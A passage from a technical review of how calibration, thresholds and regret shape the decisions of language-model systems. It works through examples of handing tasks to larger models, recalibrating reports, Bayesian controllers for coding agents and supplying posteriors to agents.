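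### Equal errors, unequal regret

Suppose half of the small model's tasks have an exact posterior of 0.70 and the other half 0.95. The best policy is to hand over the harder tasks, at a cost of 0.25 each, and finish the easier ones, at an expected cost of 0.05 each, for an average of 0.15. *Regret* is the extra expected cost of basing decisions on the reported posterior instead of the exact one.

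An overconfident model reports 0.80 for the harder tasks and 0.95 for the easier ones. It therefore finishes the harder tasks, with an expected loss of 0.30 each, instead of handing them over for a loss of 0.25, and its average regret is 0.025. An underconfident model reports 0.70 and 0.85. It is just as inaccurate, but both reports are on the correct side of the 0.75 threshold, so it has no regret. A constant model reports 0.825, the overall success rate, for every task. It is perfectly calibrated, but it finishes every task, so its average regret is also 0.025.

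The table adds the regret at two other thresholds, which apply if the handover fee is 0.25 or zero.

| Model | Reports | Mean absolute error | Calibration error | Regret at 0.65 | Regret at 0.75 | Regret at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Underconfident | 0.70, 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Constant | 0.825, 0.825 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

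The overconfident and underconfident models also have the same Brier score and rank the tasks equally well. The overconfident model has the lower average log-odds error, 0.27 compared with 0.60, even though the underconfident model is better at the 0.75 threshold. No score calculated without the threshold can show which model is better here, because that changes with the handover fee.

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that carry out an action only if its predicted risk is below a threshold. A small error changes the decision if it moves the predicted risk across the threshold, while a much larger error may have no effect if the prediction stays on the same side.

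### How much an error can cost

Shaikh proves an upper limit on regret. Let L be the cost of a wrong answer, t the threshold, b the exact posterior and q the report. At t the two actions cost the same, and every point of difference between b and t adds L/100 to the gap between their costs. Choosing the wrong action therefore costs L × |b − t|. The program chooses wrongly only if b and q are on opposite sides of t. But then t lies between them, so |b − t| cannot exceed |b − q|. Averaging over all cases gives

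regret ≤ L × mean absolute error

For the overconfident model, the regret is 0.025 and the limit is 0.05.

The proof needs a threshold at which the two actions cost the same. Shaikh first claimed the result for every threshold, then retracted the claim after finding a counterexample. Suppose someone sets the threshold at 0.50 although the costs imply 0.75. The exact posterior is 0.49 and the report is 0.51. The exact posterior would lead to a handover, which costs 0.25, but the report leads the program to finish, which costs 0.51. An error of 0.02 has added 0.26 to the cost. For a badly chosen threshold, the limit needs an extra term:

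regret ≤ L × mean absolute error + (cost gap at the threshold) × (share of cases where the decisions differ)

With such a threshold, errors can also save money. If the exact posterior is 0.51 and the model reports 0.49, the mistaken handover costs 0.25 instead of 0.49.

Regret is often far below the limit. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a constant bias in the reports is equivalent to moving the threshold, and that a larger bias never reduces regret when the original threshold is right. If every report is 5 points too high, a program with a threshold of 0.75 acts as if it applied a threshold of 0.70 to the exact posteriors, so it chooses the wrong action only for tasks whose exact posteriors are between 0.70 and 0.75. If the exact posteriors were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the regret would be 0.00125, a fortieth of the limit, and doubling the bias would quadruple the regret.

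The mean absolute error is at most the square root of the excess Brier score, so the first limit also implies

regret ≤ L × √(excess Brier score)

This version is looser, at 0.071 for the overconfident model, but more practical. Although the excess is usually unknown, the difference between two models' excesses equals the difference between their ordinary Brier scores if both models see the same evidence. A developer can therefore lower the limit by lowering the Brier score, without knowing the best possible score. Calibration error provides no such limit, as the constant model shows.

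### Shaikh's simulation and first test on real models

Shaikh simulated 40,000 tasks with the costs above. The small model could solve 60% of them. It worked in 40 steps, each of which cost 0.002 and gave a noisy signal of whether the model would succeed. Shaikh then made some of the failures "confidently wrong" by giving them the same kind of signals as successes. Without such failures, the system got 95.2% of final answers right. When 30% of failures were confidently wrong, this fell to 85.7%. The system also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, although more tasks needed help than the signals indicated.

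Better calibration would hardly have helped here, although Shaikh concludes that calibration limits such a system more than its decision rule does. The confidently wrong failures are 12% of all tasks, and their signals look just like those of the 60% that succeed. By the last step, the exact posterior for a task with such signals is therefore 60/72, or 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.75, so a perfectly calibrated model would finish these tasks too. The posterior would fall below the threshold only if more than half of the failures looked like successes. Accuracy fell mainly because the signals had become less informative, and the remedy is better evidence, such as the comparison with another model's answer that Shaikh suggests.

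The test on real models used 257 programming tasks and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The small model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. Shaikh estimated the small model's chance of success with a statistical model fitted to its token probabilities, and updated the estimate as the small model wrote. The small model did not state a probability itself.

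The first of three predictions Shaikh published before the test was that handing over to the larger model mid-answer would beat waiting for the complete answer at equal cost. Handing over mid-answer reached 75% accuracy with 14,841 generated tokens instead of 21,273, a saving of 30%. This count treats tokens from both models equally, although a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation. The saved tokens come from the cheaper model's unfinished answers, so the saving in money is probably less than 30%. The second prediction was that the estimate would rank the tasks better as the answer progressed, and its AUROC did rise from 0.51 to 0.76.

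The third prediction was that the advantage would shrink as calibration error grew, but Shaikh has not tested it on real models. It is the only one of the three that concerns calibration, because AUROC and a cost comparison across all fixed thresholds depend only on rank order. The test therefore supports handing over early but does not settle the claim about calibration.

In the test, the stronger model's success rate also depended on which tasks it received. It solved only 54 of the 97 tasks that the small model failed. With a fee of 0.15, its average success rate implies a threshold of 0.66. If its chance of solving a task depends only on whether the small model would have succeeded, the correct threshold is 0.68, so using the average would have been close enough here.

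### What calibration guarantees

If a program has only a calibrated report to act on, it cannot do better than to treat the report as the true probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, gives a short proof. Because the reports are calibrated, the hypothesis is true in a fraction q of the cases with report q. Each action's expected loss, calculated from q, therefore equals its average loss over those cases, so the action with the lowest expected loss is the best one for that group. This holds for every q.

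The constant model satisfies this guarantee despite its regret. A program that receives only the report 0.825 can either finish every task, for an average loss of 0.175, or hand them all over, for an average loss of 0.25, so it is right to finish them. A lower loss would require distinguishing the harder tasks from the easier ones.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, split regret into the same two parts as the excess Brier score, miscalibration and grouping. The overconfident model's regret is all miscalibration, and changing its 0.80 to 0.70 removes it. The constant model's regret is all grouping. They also show how to limit the grouping part. If v is the variance of the exact posteriors among cases with the same report, and c is their average, then

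grouping regret ≤ ½ L × ( √(v + (c − t)²) − |c − t| )

For the constant model, v is 0.0156 and c is 0.825, so the limit on regret is 0.035. The actual regret is 0.025. Grouping can increase regret the most when c is close to the threshold, because cases with the same report are then most likely to need different actions.

They tested these measures on six pretrained language classifiers, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. Their estimate of the miscalibration part explained 88% of the variation in how much a standard recalibration method improved decisions. Ordinary calibration errors predicted the improvement very poorly, because much of the miscalibration did not change any decision at the threshold in use.

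A weaker property than full calibration can be enough if the possible decisions are known. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines *decision calibration* for a chosen set of loss functions and decision rules. For each combination, the average loss calculated from the predictions must equal the average loss the user actually incurs. The rule designed for the user's own loss function then does at least as well as the rules designed for any others in the set, and the user knows the average loss in advance.

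The three models show why these are separate benefits.

| Model | Cost calculated from its reports | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| Underconfident | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Constant | 0.175 | 0.175 |

The underconfident model leads to the best decisions but makes them look more expensive than they are, so a manager who budgets from its reports would set aside a third too much.

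Decision calibration at one threshold is easy to achieve. Suppose a model reports 0.85 for tasks whose exact posterior is 0.95, and equally often reports 0.95 for tasks whose exact posterior is 0.85. Its calibration error is 0.10 and its ranking is backwards. But with a threshold of 0.75, it correctly chooses to finish every task, and the average cost calculated from its reports equals the actual average cost of 0.10. When there are only two outcomes, decision calibration for every pair of actions and every set of costs amounts to ordinary calibration.

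The definition helps more when there are many outcomes, because full calibration then requires checking every combination of probabilities a model might report, and the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues prove that if users choose among a limited number of actions, a manageable amount of data is enough to test and correct the predictions. They tried their correction on an image classifier for seven kinds of skin lesion, with a hospital deciding whether to treat. Before the correction, the hospital's actual losses were generally much higher than the predictions implied. Afterwards the two almost matched, though the decisions improved only slightly.

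They also show that the common "confidence" version of calibration suits a user who either accepts the model's top answer or takes a fixed penalty for saying "I don't know". This is close to Shaikh's handover problem. Confidence calibration is not enough for a doctor when a false alarm and a miss do different amounts of harm. The earlier model that reported 80% when the true posterior was 70%, and 20% when it was 10%, had a confidence calibration error of zero, but a doctor who treats above 75% would still wrongly treat everyone in the first group.

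All these guarantees concern averages. Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital cannot use them to promise an individual patient a low expected loss.

### Forecasts for users with unknown costs

The developer of a forecasting model often doesn't know what its users will do with the forecasts. In *U-Calibration*, Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) give an example in which forecasts with a good Brier score still serve some users badly. An event happens half the time. A forecaster always says 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases, for a Brier score of 0.20. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is worse.

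Now suppose a user should bet on the event whenever its probability is above 10%. A bet on "yes" wins 0.9 if the event happens and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on "no" wins 0.1 if the event doesn't happen and loses 0.9 if it does. Someone who trusts the forecaster earns 0.30 per round on average, while someone who always assumes 50% bets on "yes" every time and earns 0.40. The trusting user earns less because they bet on "no" when the forecast is 0%, although the event happens in 20% of those cases, which is above the 10% threshold. Recalibrating the forecasts to 20% and 80% would remove the difference.

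The researchers also prove that a user whose gains and losses are between −1 and 1 can lose at most four times the calibration error by trusting the forecasts instead of a constant forecast of the overall frequency. They call this loss "regret". It is smaller than the regret in the handover example, which is measured against exact posteriors, and it is zero for the constant model.

The *U-calibration error* is the largest such regret for any user with bounded gains and losses. Calculating it exactly means searching over all possible users, but an evaluator can get within a factor of two by searching only for the worst threshold in threshold decisions. A forecaster can have a low U-calibration error and still be poorly calibrated. For example, if a forecaster moves each forecast of 50% by a tiny, different amount towards the correct outcome, every forecast becomes unique and the calibration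 error rises to about 0.5, but no user is worse off.

*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) instead measures the most that any user could gain from recalibration. For the overconfident model with an error cost of 1, the gain is largest at a threshold just below 0.80, where it is almost 0.05, twice the gain at 0.75. An average over many thresholds would hide this peak, so evaluators who don't know the users' costs should plot regret against the threshold.

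### When rank order is enough

Some decisions use only the order of the reported probabilities. A clinic with ten open appointments can call the ten patients with the highest reported risks, and any distortion that preserves the order gives the same list. This assumes that patients with the same risk would benefit equally from an appointment. If treatment prevents ten times as much harm for one patient as for another, a 20% risk for the first matters more than a 60% risk for the second, so the clinic needs the size of each risk as well as the order.

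Rank order can also be enough for a threshold rule if someone has labelled cases (past cases with known outcomes). Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating when the outcome's frequency never falls as the reported probability rises. For the overconfident model, raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.85 gives the right action on every task. However, finding that threshold takes the same data as recalibrating, and a new one is needed if the costs change. The Bradley–Terry paper mainly tests models with a threshold chosen before further training, because developers often lack the labelled cases to choose another. With the threshold fixed, an update that shifts all the reports can cause new regret even if it preserves their ranking.

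Tuning thresholds can require little labelled data. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, tuned them for chains of language models that pass hard questions on to larger models. Their method, which modelled how the confidence of neighbouring models was related, worked well with 30 or fewer labelled examples. They note that passing on questions by confidence does not require calibration, but predicting the resulting error rate does. Tied reports are harder to fix, because no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones reported with the same confidence. GPT-4o mini's token probabilities gave perfect confidence on 45.7% of the questions in one set.

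*GRIMIP* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of a model ranking options well while predicting their values poorly, though for a different kind of prediction. The researchers used a language model to choose settings for a program that solves scheduling and planning problems. In each round, the model proposed three sets of settings and predicted a score and an uncertainty for each. Lower scores meant faster progress. A formula then chose one set to try. For an audit on 100 problems, the researchers also ran the sets that the formula had rejected, which gave true scores for 2,019 proposals in 673 groups of three.

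| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better of two proposals ranked first | 70.2% | 50% by chance |
| Best of three ranked first | 65.2% | 33% by chance |
| Spearman correlation within groups | 0.43 | 0 by chance |
| Mean absolute error | 28.6 | average score 195.3 |
| True score within one stated standard deviation | 48.3% | 68.3% if calibrated |

The model's score predictions were too optimistic and too confident, but it ranked the proposals much better than chance. Its ranking also improved with feedback. On the 31 problems that lasted at least eight rounds, it ordered 66.8% of pairs correctly in the first four rounds and 76.3% in the next four.

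Luo and colleagues then corrected the stated uncertainties as results came in. More true scores fell within the stated range, but the final settings were no better. They found that the larger uncertainties led to too many of the few trials being used for exploration. This supports their view that the ranking mattered more than calibrated uncertainty. But the method does not use rank order alone, because its formula also compares each predicted score with the best score so far. The values of the predicted scores can therefore affect the choice when the uncertainties differ.

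### When the numbers themselves matter

A program without labelled cases has to apply the threshold implied by its loss function directly to the reported probabilities, so their numerical values matter. These values also matter when the program can choose to get more information before deciding. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask a clarifying question before acting, uses the *expected value of perfect information*, which is how much the expected loss would fall if the decision-maker learned the truth first.

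Suppose the program in the handover example can pay 0.08 for a check that shows for certain whether the small model's answer is right. The program then hands over only the wrong answers.

value of the check = cost of the best action without it − 0.25 × (1 − b)

When the exact posterior is 0.70, the check has a value of 0.175 and is worth running. At 0.95 its value is 0.0375, and it is not worth running. The overconfident model reports 0.80 instead of 0.70, which implies a value of 0.15, so the program still makes the right choice in both cases. The underconfident model reports 0.85 instead of 0.95, which implies a value of 0.1125, so the program runs the check unnecessarily and loses 0.0425 on each of the easier tasks. The same error was harmless when the program could only finish or hand over.

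The right threshold also depends on the value of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, a rule that only compared finishing with an immediate handover started with a threshold of 0.828, because it counted the computation for all 39 remaining steps. This was above the prior of 0.60, so the rule handed over 62% of the tasks after the first signal. A rule that also included the value of future signals used thresholds below 0.10 until the last step. It handed over 40% of the tasks in total, compared with 68% for the simpler rule, and got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, with less computation.

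Combining reports also requires accurate probabilities, even if each source ranks its own cases perfectly. Suppose two independent sources each give a hypothesis an exact posterior of 70%, starting from a prior of 50%. Multiplying the odds gives a combined posterior of 84%. If each source reports 80% instead, the result is 94%, which would wrongly trigger an action with a 90% threshold.

The rule for combining the reports can also be wrong. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) compares rules in simulated settings, including one where averaging the probabilities is exact and another where multiplying the odds is exact. It measures the cost of using the wrong rule when a program can pay for a review or risk releasing a faulty answer. A combined fault probability of 30% justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss from releasing a faulty answer, but not one that costs 40%. As with a single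 report, the wrong rule adds cost only when it changes the action.

### Rare and expensive events

Suppose a harm costs $100, and a precaution that fully prevents it costs $1. The precaution is worth taking when the risk is above 1%. If the exact posterior is 2% but the model reports 0.1%, a program acting on that report skips the precaution. The expected cost is then $2 instead of $1, so an error of 1.9 percentage points doubles it. If the exact posterior were 50%, the same error would not change the decision.

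As in the screening programme, averages can hide this failure. Suppose one case in 100 has a risk of 2%, the others have a risk of 0.1%, and the model reports 0.1% for all of them. Its mean absolute error and calibration error are both only 0.019 percentage points. The Brier score is 0.0012, and correcting the error would lower it by less than 0.000004. But the average regret is 0.01 per case, about 9% of the lowest achievable loss. The log-odds error is easier to notice because it is 3.0 for each high-risk case.

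Reporting too high a risk can cause even greater loss overall. If the model instead reported 2% for every case, the program would always take the precaution. It would lose 0.9 unnecessarily on each low-risk case, and the average regret would be 0.89. Raising every report to be safe may therefore cause far more loss than the original error.

Detecting the original error from outcomes alone would take about 110,000 randomly chosen cases, because the overall frequency of harm is 0.119% and the model reports 0.1%. An evaluator who can use the evidence to pick out high-risk cases needs far fewer. Among 200 such cases, about four should end in harm, while the model's reports imply 0.2.

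## Correcting the report or computing the posterior outside the model

If a model reports inaccurate posteriors, a developer can get better ones without changing the model. Software can recalibrate the reports, which means converting each one into a more accurate number before anything acts on it. Software can also compute the posterior itself, using the model only as a source of evidence.

### Fitting a curve from report to frequency

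Recalibration starts with cases in which the model reported a posterior and the outcome is now known. The developer sets some of these cases aside for testing and uses the rest to estimate how often the hypothesis is true at each reported probability. The developer then uses that frequency in place of the model's report.

The simplest estimate is a straight line on the log-odds scale:

corrected log odds = s × reported log odds + c

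A slope s above 1 moves reports that are too close to 50% towards 0% and 100%, while c corrects reports that are consistently too high or too low. The hedging model from the four-case table reports 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 when the exact posteriors are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. Its best-fitting line has s = 2.43 and c = 0, which changes the reports to 0.11, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.89. Dixon used the same kind of fit to convert phrase probabilities into posteriors.

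The alternative is a curve that can take any shape as long as it never falls. Suppose the model reported 20%, 30% and 40% in 100 cases each, and the hypothesis was true in 12, 10 and 25 of them. The hypothesis was true less often when the model reported 30% than when it reported 20%, so the fit merges those two groups and assigns 11% to both. Reports of 40% become 25%. With enough cases, such a curve would correct the hedging model completely. The curve needs more data than the line, which has only two parameters.

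Finally, the developer applies the correction to the reserved cases and checks whether it lowers the calibration error and the Brier score. Testing the correction on the cases used to fit it would underestimate its error on new cases, because the fit partly follows chance patterns in its own data.

A correction can also fail when the population changes. A model that ignores the prior reports 91% after every positive mammogram. A correction curve fitted in a screening programme where 1% of the women have cancer correctly turns 91% into 9%. In a clinic where 10% of the women have cancer, the exact posterior after the same result is 53%, but the curve still gives 9%.

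### Two cases with the same report

The same difficulty can arise within a single population. The model that gives the prior half its proper weight reports 50% for a woman with a 1% prior and one positive mammogram, although the exact posterior is 9.2%. It also reports 50% when the prior is 50% and the evidence is uninformative (a likelihood ratio of 1), and in that case the exact posterior is 50%.

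As with the two-level model, a recalibration curve that uses only the report cannot separate these cases. If they are equally common, the hypothesis is true in 29.6% of them, so recalibration changes both reports to 29.6%.

| | 1% prior, positive test | 50% prior, uninformative evidence | Mean absolute error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 50% | 50% | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Recalibrated | 29.6% | 29.6% | 0.204 | 0 |
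| Exact | 9.2% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Recalibration has removed all the calibration error and halved the excess Brier score, from 0.083 to 0.042, but the mean absolute error is unchanged. A program that acts on probabilities above 20% still acts in both cases.

A correction with a second input can solve the problem. If a model gives the prior a weight of a and the evidence a weight of b, then

exact log odds = reported log odds / b + (1 − a/b) × prior log odds

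For the model above, this means adding half the prior log odds to the log odds of each report, which gives 9% in the first case and 50% in the second. The developer has to know the prior in each case and the model's two weights.

### Correcting probabilities that agents send each other

One agent's report is often another agent's evidence. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study two agents that see different parts of a problem and take turns sending short messages. They begin with a puzzle in which three hidden bits, each +1 or −1, determine the probability that the answer is "yes":

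½ + 0.20 b₁ + 0.15 b₁b₂ + 0.10 b₁b₂b₃

Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. If b₁ is +1, Alice's first message is 70%. Bob can infer b₁ from it, and after taking b₂ into account he replies 85% or 55%. Alice can then work out b₂ and compute the full posterior, which may be as low as 45%. If they can send only the answer they favour, Bob says "yes" at both 85% and 55%, so Alice learns nothing from him. They then settle on the less probable answer in a quarter of cases.

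This works only if the messages are accurate. Shi and colleagues model two ways in which a report can be distorted:

report = ½ + c × (posterior − ½) + λ × (previous message − ½)

A value of c above 1 makes the agent overconfident. A positive λ pulls its report towards the other agent's previous message. If c and λ are both 0.5, the report is the average of the agent's posterior and the previous message. A report of 60% could then mean that the posterior is 50% and the previous message was 70%, or the reverse, so a correction needs the previous message as well as the report. Shi and colleagues prove that, in their puzzle, a correction that uses both recovers the posterior for any positive c and any λ, given enough data and an accurate previous message.

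Their procedure trains a separate small neural network for each round. It runs the agents on labelled examples and trains the network to predict the right answer from the raw report and the previous corrected message. It then passes the corrected report to the next round.

They tested it on 6 × 6 mazes. Two agents each see a map with half of the cells hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents' messages give a probability for each of the four possible moves. In one experiment, they trained small networks on the task and deliberately distorted their messages. When the distortion affected only confidence, a correction based on the current report alone recovered a substantial part of the lost success. When the distortion also pulled each message towards the previous one, the correction with both inputs recovered nearly all of it.

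The experiment with language models used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Sending written probabilities instead of naming a move helped GPT-4.1-mini only a little and did not help the other three. With a correction fitted on 100 other mazes, every model's average success rate after four rounds at least doubled.

Much of that gain may have come from the layout of the mazes. The route runs from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move is down or right 97% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore tried a rule that replaces any report favouring up or left with 50% down and 50% right. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the fitted correction. For GPT-5, the fitted correction was slightly better after several rounds. To that extent, the fitted correction supplied a prior that the models had neglected.

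Success also stayed far below what the small trained networks achieved. The correction uses only the messages, so it cannot restore information about the maze that an agent never put into them. Sending full written responses instead of probabilities did not help either. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes this way, although GPT-5.4-nano solves more than 85% when given the whole map.

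### Keeping the belief in ordinary code

A developer can compute the posterior outside the model instead of correcting the one it reports. In *Bayesian Control for Coding Agents* (Papamarkou, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program, and separate software tracks the probability that the program is correct, meaning that it would pass a full set of tests. Running the full set may take a lot of resources. Less demanding sources of evidence are a syntax check, a set of public tests, and a pass-or-fail verdict from a small language model.

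The prior is the share of the model's past first attempts that were correct. To measure each check's reliability, the researchers ran it on programs whose correctness they knew and counted how often it passed the correct ones and the faulty ones. They added one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each count so that no estimated rate is exactly 0% or 100%. Applying Bayes' rule then takes one line of code. Suppose the prior is 20%, and the public tests pass 90% of correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 9 and raises the probability that the program is correct to 69%, while a failure lowers it to 2.7%.

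Asking the model for a revised program also changes the probability, because a revision can fix a faulty program or break a correct one:

new probability = b × (1 − break rate) + (1 − b) × fix rate

The controller compares the expected value of each possible next step. Suppose a verified correct program adds 100 units of value, running the full tests subtracts 30 and running the public tests subtracts 2. If the program has a 20% chance of being correct, running the full tests immediately is worth 20 − 30 = −10, and stopping is worth 0. The program has a 26% chance of passing the public tests. A pass raises the probability that it is correct to 69%, so running the full tests is then worth 69 − 30 = 39. Running the public tests first is therefore worth 0.26 × 39 − 2, or about 8 units, so the controller should run them.

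The researchers compared two such controllers with eight simpler policies, using six language models and nine collections of programming tasks. They replayed recorded programs instead of generating new ones during the test. The best policy depended mainly on the cost of the full tests relative to the value of a correct program:

| Cost of full tests / value of a correct program | Best policy |
|---|---|
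| Below about 0.1 | Run the full tests every time |
| About 0.1 to 1 | Run them only if the public tests pass |
| About 1 or more | Bayesian controller |

The simple rule does well in the middle row because one public test result is often enough to decide. The Bayesian controllers usually made the same choice as the simple rule there.

The last row is less impressive than it looks. When the full tests cost at least as much as a correct program is worth, running them can never raise the expected score, whatever the posterior. The best policy is to stop at once and score zero, which none of the eight simpler policies did. The largest measured gains seem to have arisen this way. On SWE-Bench, a collection of repairs to real software, the researchers set the cost at 90 and the value at 100, so running the full tests raises the expected score only when the probability that the program is correct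 exceeds 90%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B gets 15.6% of first attempts right on one version of SWE-Bench. Always running the full tests should therefore score about 15.6 − 90 = −74.4, and the controllers' advantage over that policy was 74.8. They evidently scored about zero by submitting almost nothing. That was the right decision given the cost and value, but it depended very little on the posterior.

When the penalty for running the full tests was only 5, the better of the two controllers mostly scored within 5 units of what always running them would score. Simpler methods sometimes did much better than the controller. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b on hard contest problems, a method that lets the model revise its program using notes on its earlier failures gained 25.8 units, while the controller gained 4.0.

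The other controller, which looks only one step ahead, failed badly in several settings. On contest problems of medium difficulty, it scored 16 to 19 units below always running the full tests for four of the six models. The cause is probably a wrong prior. Whenever the controller requested a new program, it reset the probability to the model's average success rate, ignoring the first failure as evidence of the problem's difficulty. Generating a new attempt subtracts 10 units from the score and testing it subtracts 5, so the controller's calculation favors a new attempt whenever the average success rate is above 15%. The results on the hard problems fit this explanation. The controller lost 7.6 and 17.0 units with the two models whose success rates were above 15%, and at most 2.6 with the other four. The better controller plans up to three steps ahead and uses the measured fix rate, which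 was only about 7% on those problems, so it usually stopped.

Papamarkou and colleagues also tested whether the posterior could flag faulty programs written by a separate coding agent. The posterior's score averaged 0.866 over two sets of problems (higher is better), compared with 0.801 for the probability of the program's text and 0.795 for the plain share of checks passed. The plain share scored slightly higher on the medium problems. This score depends only on rank order, so it is not evidence that claims given a posterior of 69% are true 69% of the time.

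### Giving the model a better posterior

Software can also compute the exact posterior, put it in the prompt and leave the decision to the model. Any improvement in the decisions shows how much the model's own inference had worsened them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, computed the posterior outside the model in price negotiations. The model bargains for up to ten rounds with a program whose limit price, urgency and attitude (such as aggressive or conciliatory) are hidden. The researchers wrote the program, so they can calculate the exact posterior over these features after every offer. They ran the same negotiations once normally, once with the exact posterior supplied each round, and once with the hidden features revealed. They also calculated a reference strategy for comparison.

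The table divides the gap between each model's normal earnings and those of the reference strategy. The parts add up to 100%.

| Model | Gained from the exact posterior | Further gain from revealing the truth | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

When given the hidden features, Opus 4.7 earned more than the reference strategy, which is why its last figure is negative. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with the exact posterior than without it, and even being given the hidden features hardly helped, because its main problem was choosing offers.

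The exact posterior helped the stronger models little, but certainty helped them a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models struggle to act well under uncertainty, but the exact posterior may instead have remained so broad that no player could have done much with it. Distinguishing these explanations would require measuring how much an ideal player gains from replacing the model's beliefs with the exact posterior. The models' beliefs did leave room for improvement, since no frontier model's estimates of the hidden features became more accurate over the ten rounds.

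A supplied belief helped much more in games about searching for things. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) built one by hand for three text games. In a household game, the agent can ask where an object is and get a list of places with probabilities. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten places, each starts at 10%. After the agent searches three of them without finding the mug, those three drop to zero and the other seven rise to 14.3% each.

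The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Combining the belief with a tool that checks whether an action is possible improved every agent on every game. Sonnet could already complete most tasks in two of the games, so its improvement there was mainly finishing in fewer steps. It improved substantially in the third, which requires navigating a grid with a limited view. A version that stored only what the agent had already seen helped less than the full belief in the two games where the researchers compared the two.

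Part of the benefit came from the prior. In one task, Sonnet had to find an egg, which the game had put in the garbage can. Without the belief, it used up all its moves searching shelves and drawers where the game never places eggs. With the belief, which listed only the possible places, it found the egg. Updating well from an ordinary household prior would have taken longer.

To test whether the probabilities mattered, Kumar and colleagues made some places much more likely than others. With ten possible places, for example, the most likely would have a probability of 42% and the least likely 2%. Agents that saw only the list of places, in random order, eventually found about as many objects as agents that saw the probabilities, but they took longer. This shows that the agents used the probabilities, though perhaps only their order, which is all an agent needs if it always searches the most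 likely place first. The negotiators had a harder task, because they had to turn a distribution over hidden features into a price.

### Training a model to update

A more permanent remedy is to train the model on correct updates. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models*, trained language models to imitate the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule to infer a user's preferences. The models improved on the recommendation task they were trained on, and some of the improvement carried over to other tasks.

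A Bayesian teacher gives a less noisy training signal than outcomes do. If the training data contain only outcomes, about one woman in eleven with a positive mammogram is labeled "cancer" and the rest "no cancer", so a model needs many cases to learn that the probability is 9.2%. A teacher that reports probabilities can provide 9.2% every time. But someone has to specify the teacher's prior and likelihoods, and the model will learn any mistakes in them. If every training problem uses a 1% prior, the model could learn to answer 9% after a positive test without learning to use the prior. A convincing test therefore has to use priors and strengths of evidence that were not in the training data.

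Training can also make a model report more than a single probability. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, give the example of a painting that makes half of its viewers content and half sad. A 50% probability of "sad" would be correct here, but also if every viewer were torn between the two. In the first case, finding out how a person interprets the painting helps to predict their answer, while the second may require more evidence. Their method trains a model to list the different beliefs in a population, how common each is, and how the people who hold it would answer. Training uses Bayes' rule to divide the credit for each observed answer among the beliefs. If two beliefs are equally common, and one leads to "sad" 90% of the time and the other 20%, an answer of "sad" counts 82% towards the first. On data about opinions, emotions and similar judgments,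 the method reduced the error for individual groups by up to 44% compared with the best alternative.

### Whether software or the model should do the updating

Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the software coordinating an agent's models and tools should follow Bayesian principles, even if the models do not. In their example, several agents investigate an outage that could have been caused by a memory leak, a timing error or a change in another company's software. The coordinating program keeps the posterior over these three causes, updates it by treating each agent's message as evidence, and calls another agent only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost.

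They give several reasons for keeping this calculation outside the model. A model's token probabilities may concentrate on one wording while the cause of the outage is still uncertain. Studies have found that models' predictions violate rules that Bayesian updating must satisfy. Keeping the belief separate also lets the developer state costs explicitly and inspect why the system asked for more evidence or called in a person.

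The proposed update includes a reliability weight α for each source. With two hypotheses, it is

new log odds = old log odds + α × log likelihood ratio

α is the weight on evidence from the two-weight formula, but here the developer reduces it on purpose. Suppose two reviews from the same model each have a likelihood ratio of 4, and the prior is 50%. Counting both fully gives a posterior of 94%. Setting α = 0.5 gives 80%, which is correct if the second review only repeats the first but too low if the reviews are independent. To choose α, the developer therefore needs data on how often the reviews contain the same mistakes.

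Papamarkou and colleagues argue for this position with worked designs instead of experiments. They accept that ordinary prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence so far that agents perform worse without an explicit Bayesian layer. They expect the layer to matter more as tasks get longer and agents combine more sources that share errors.

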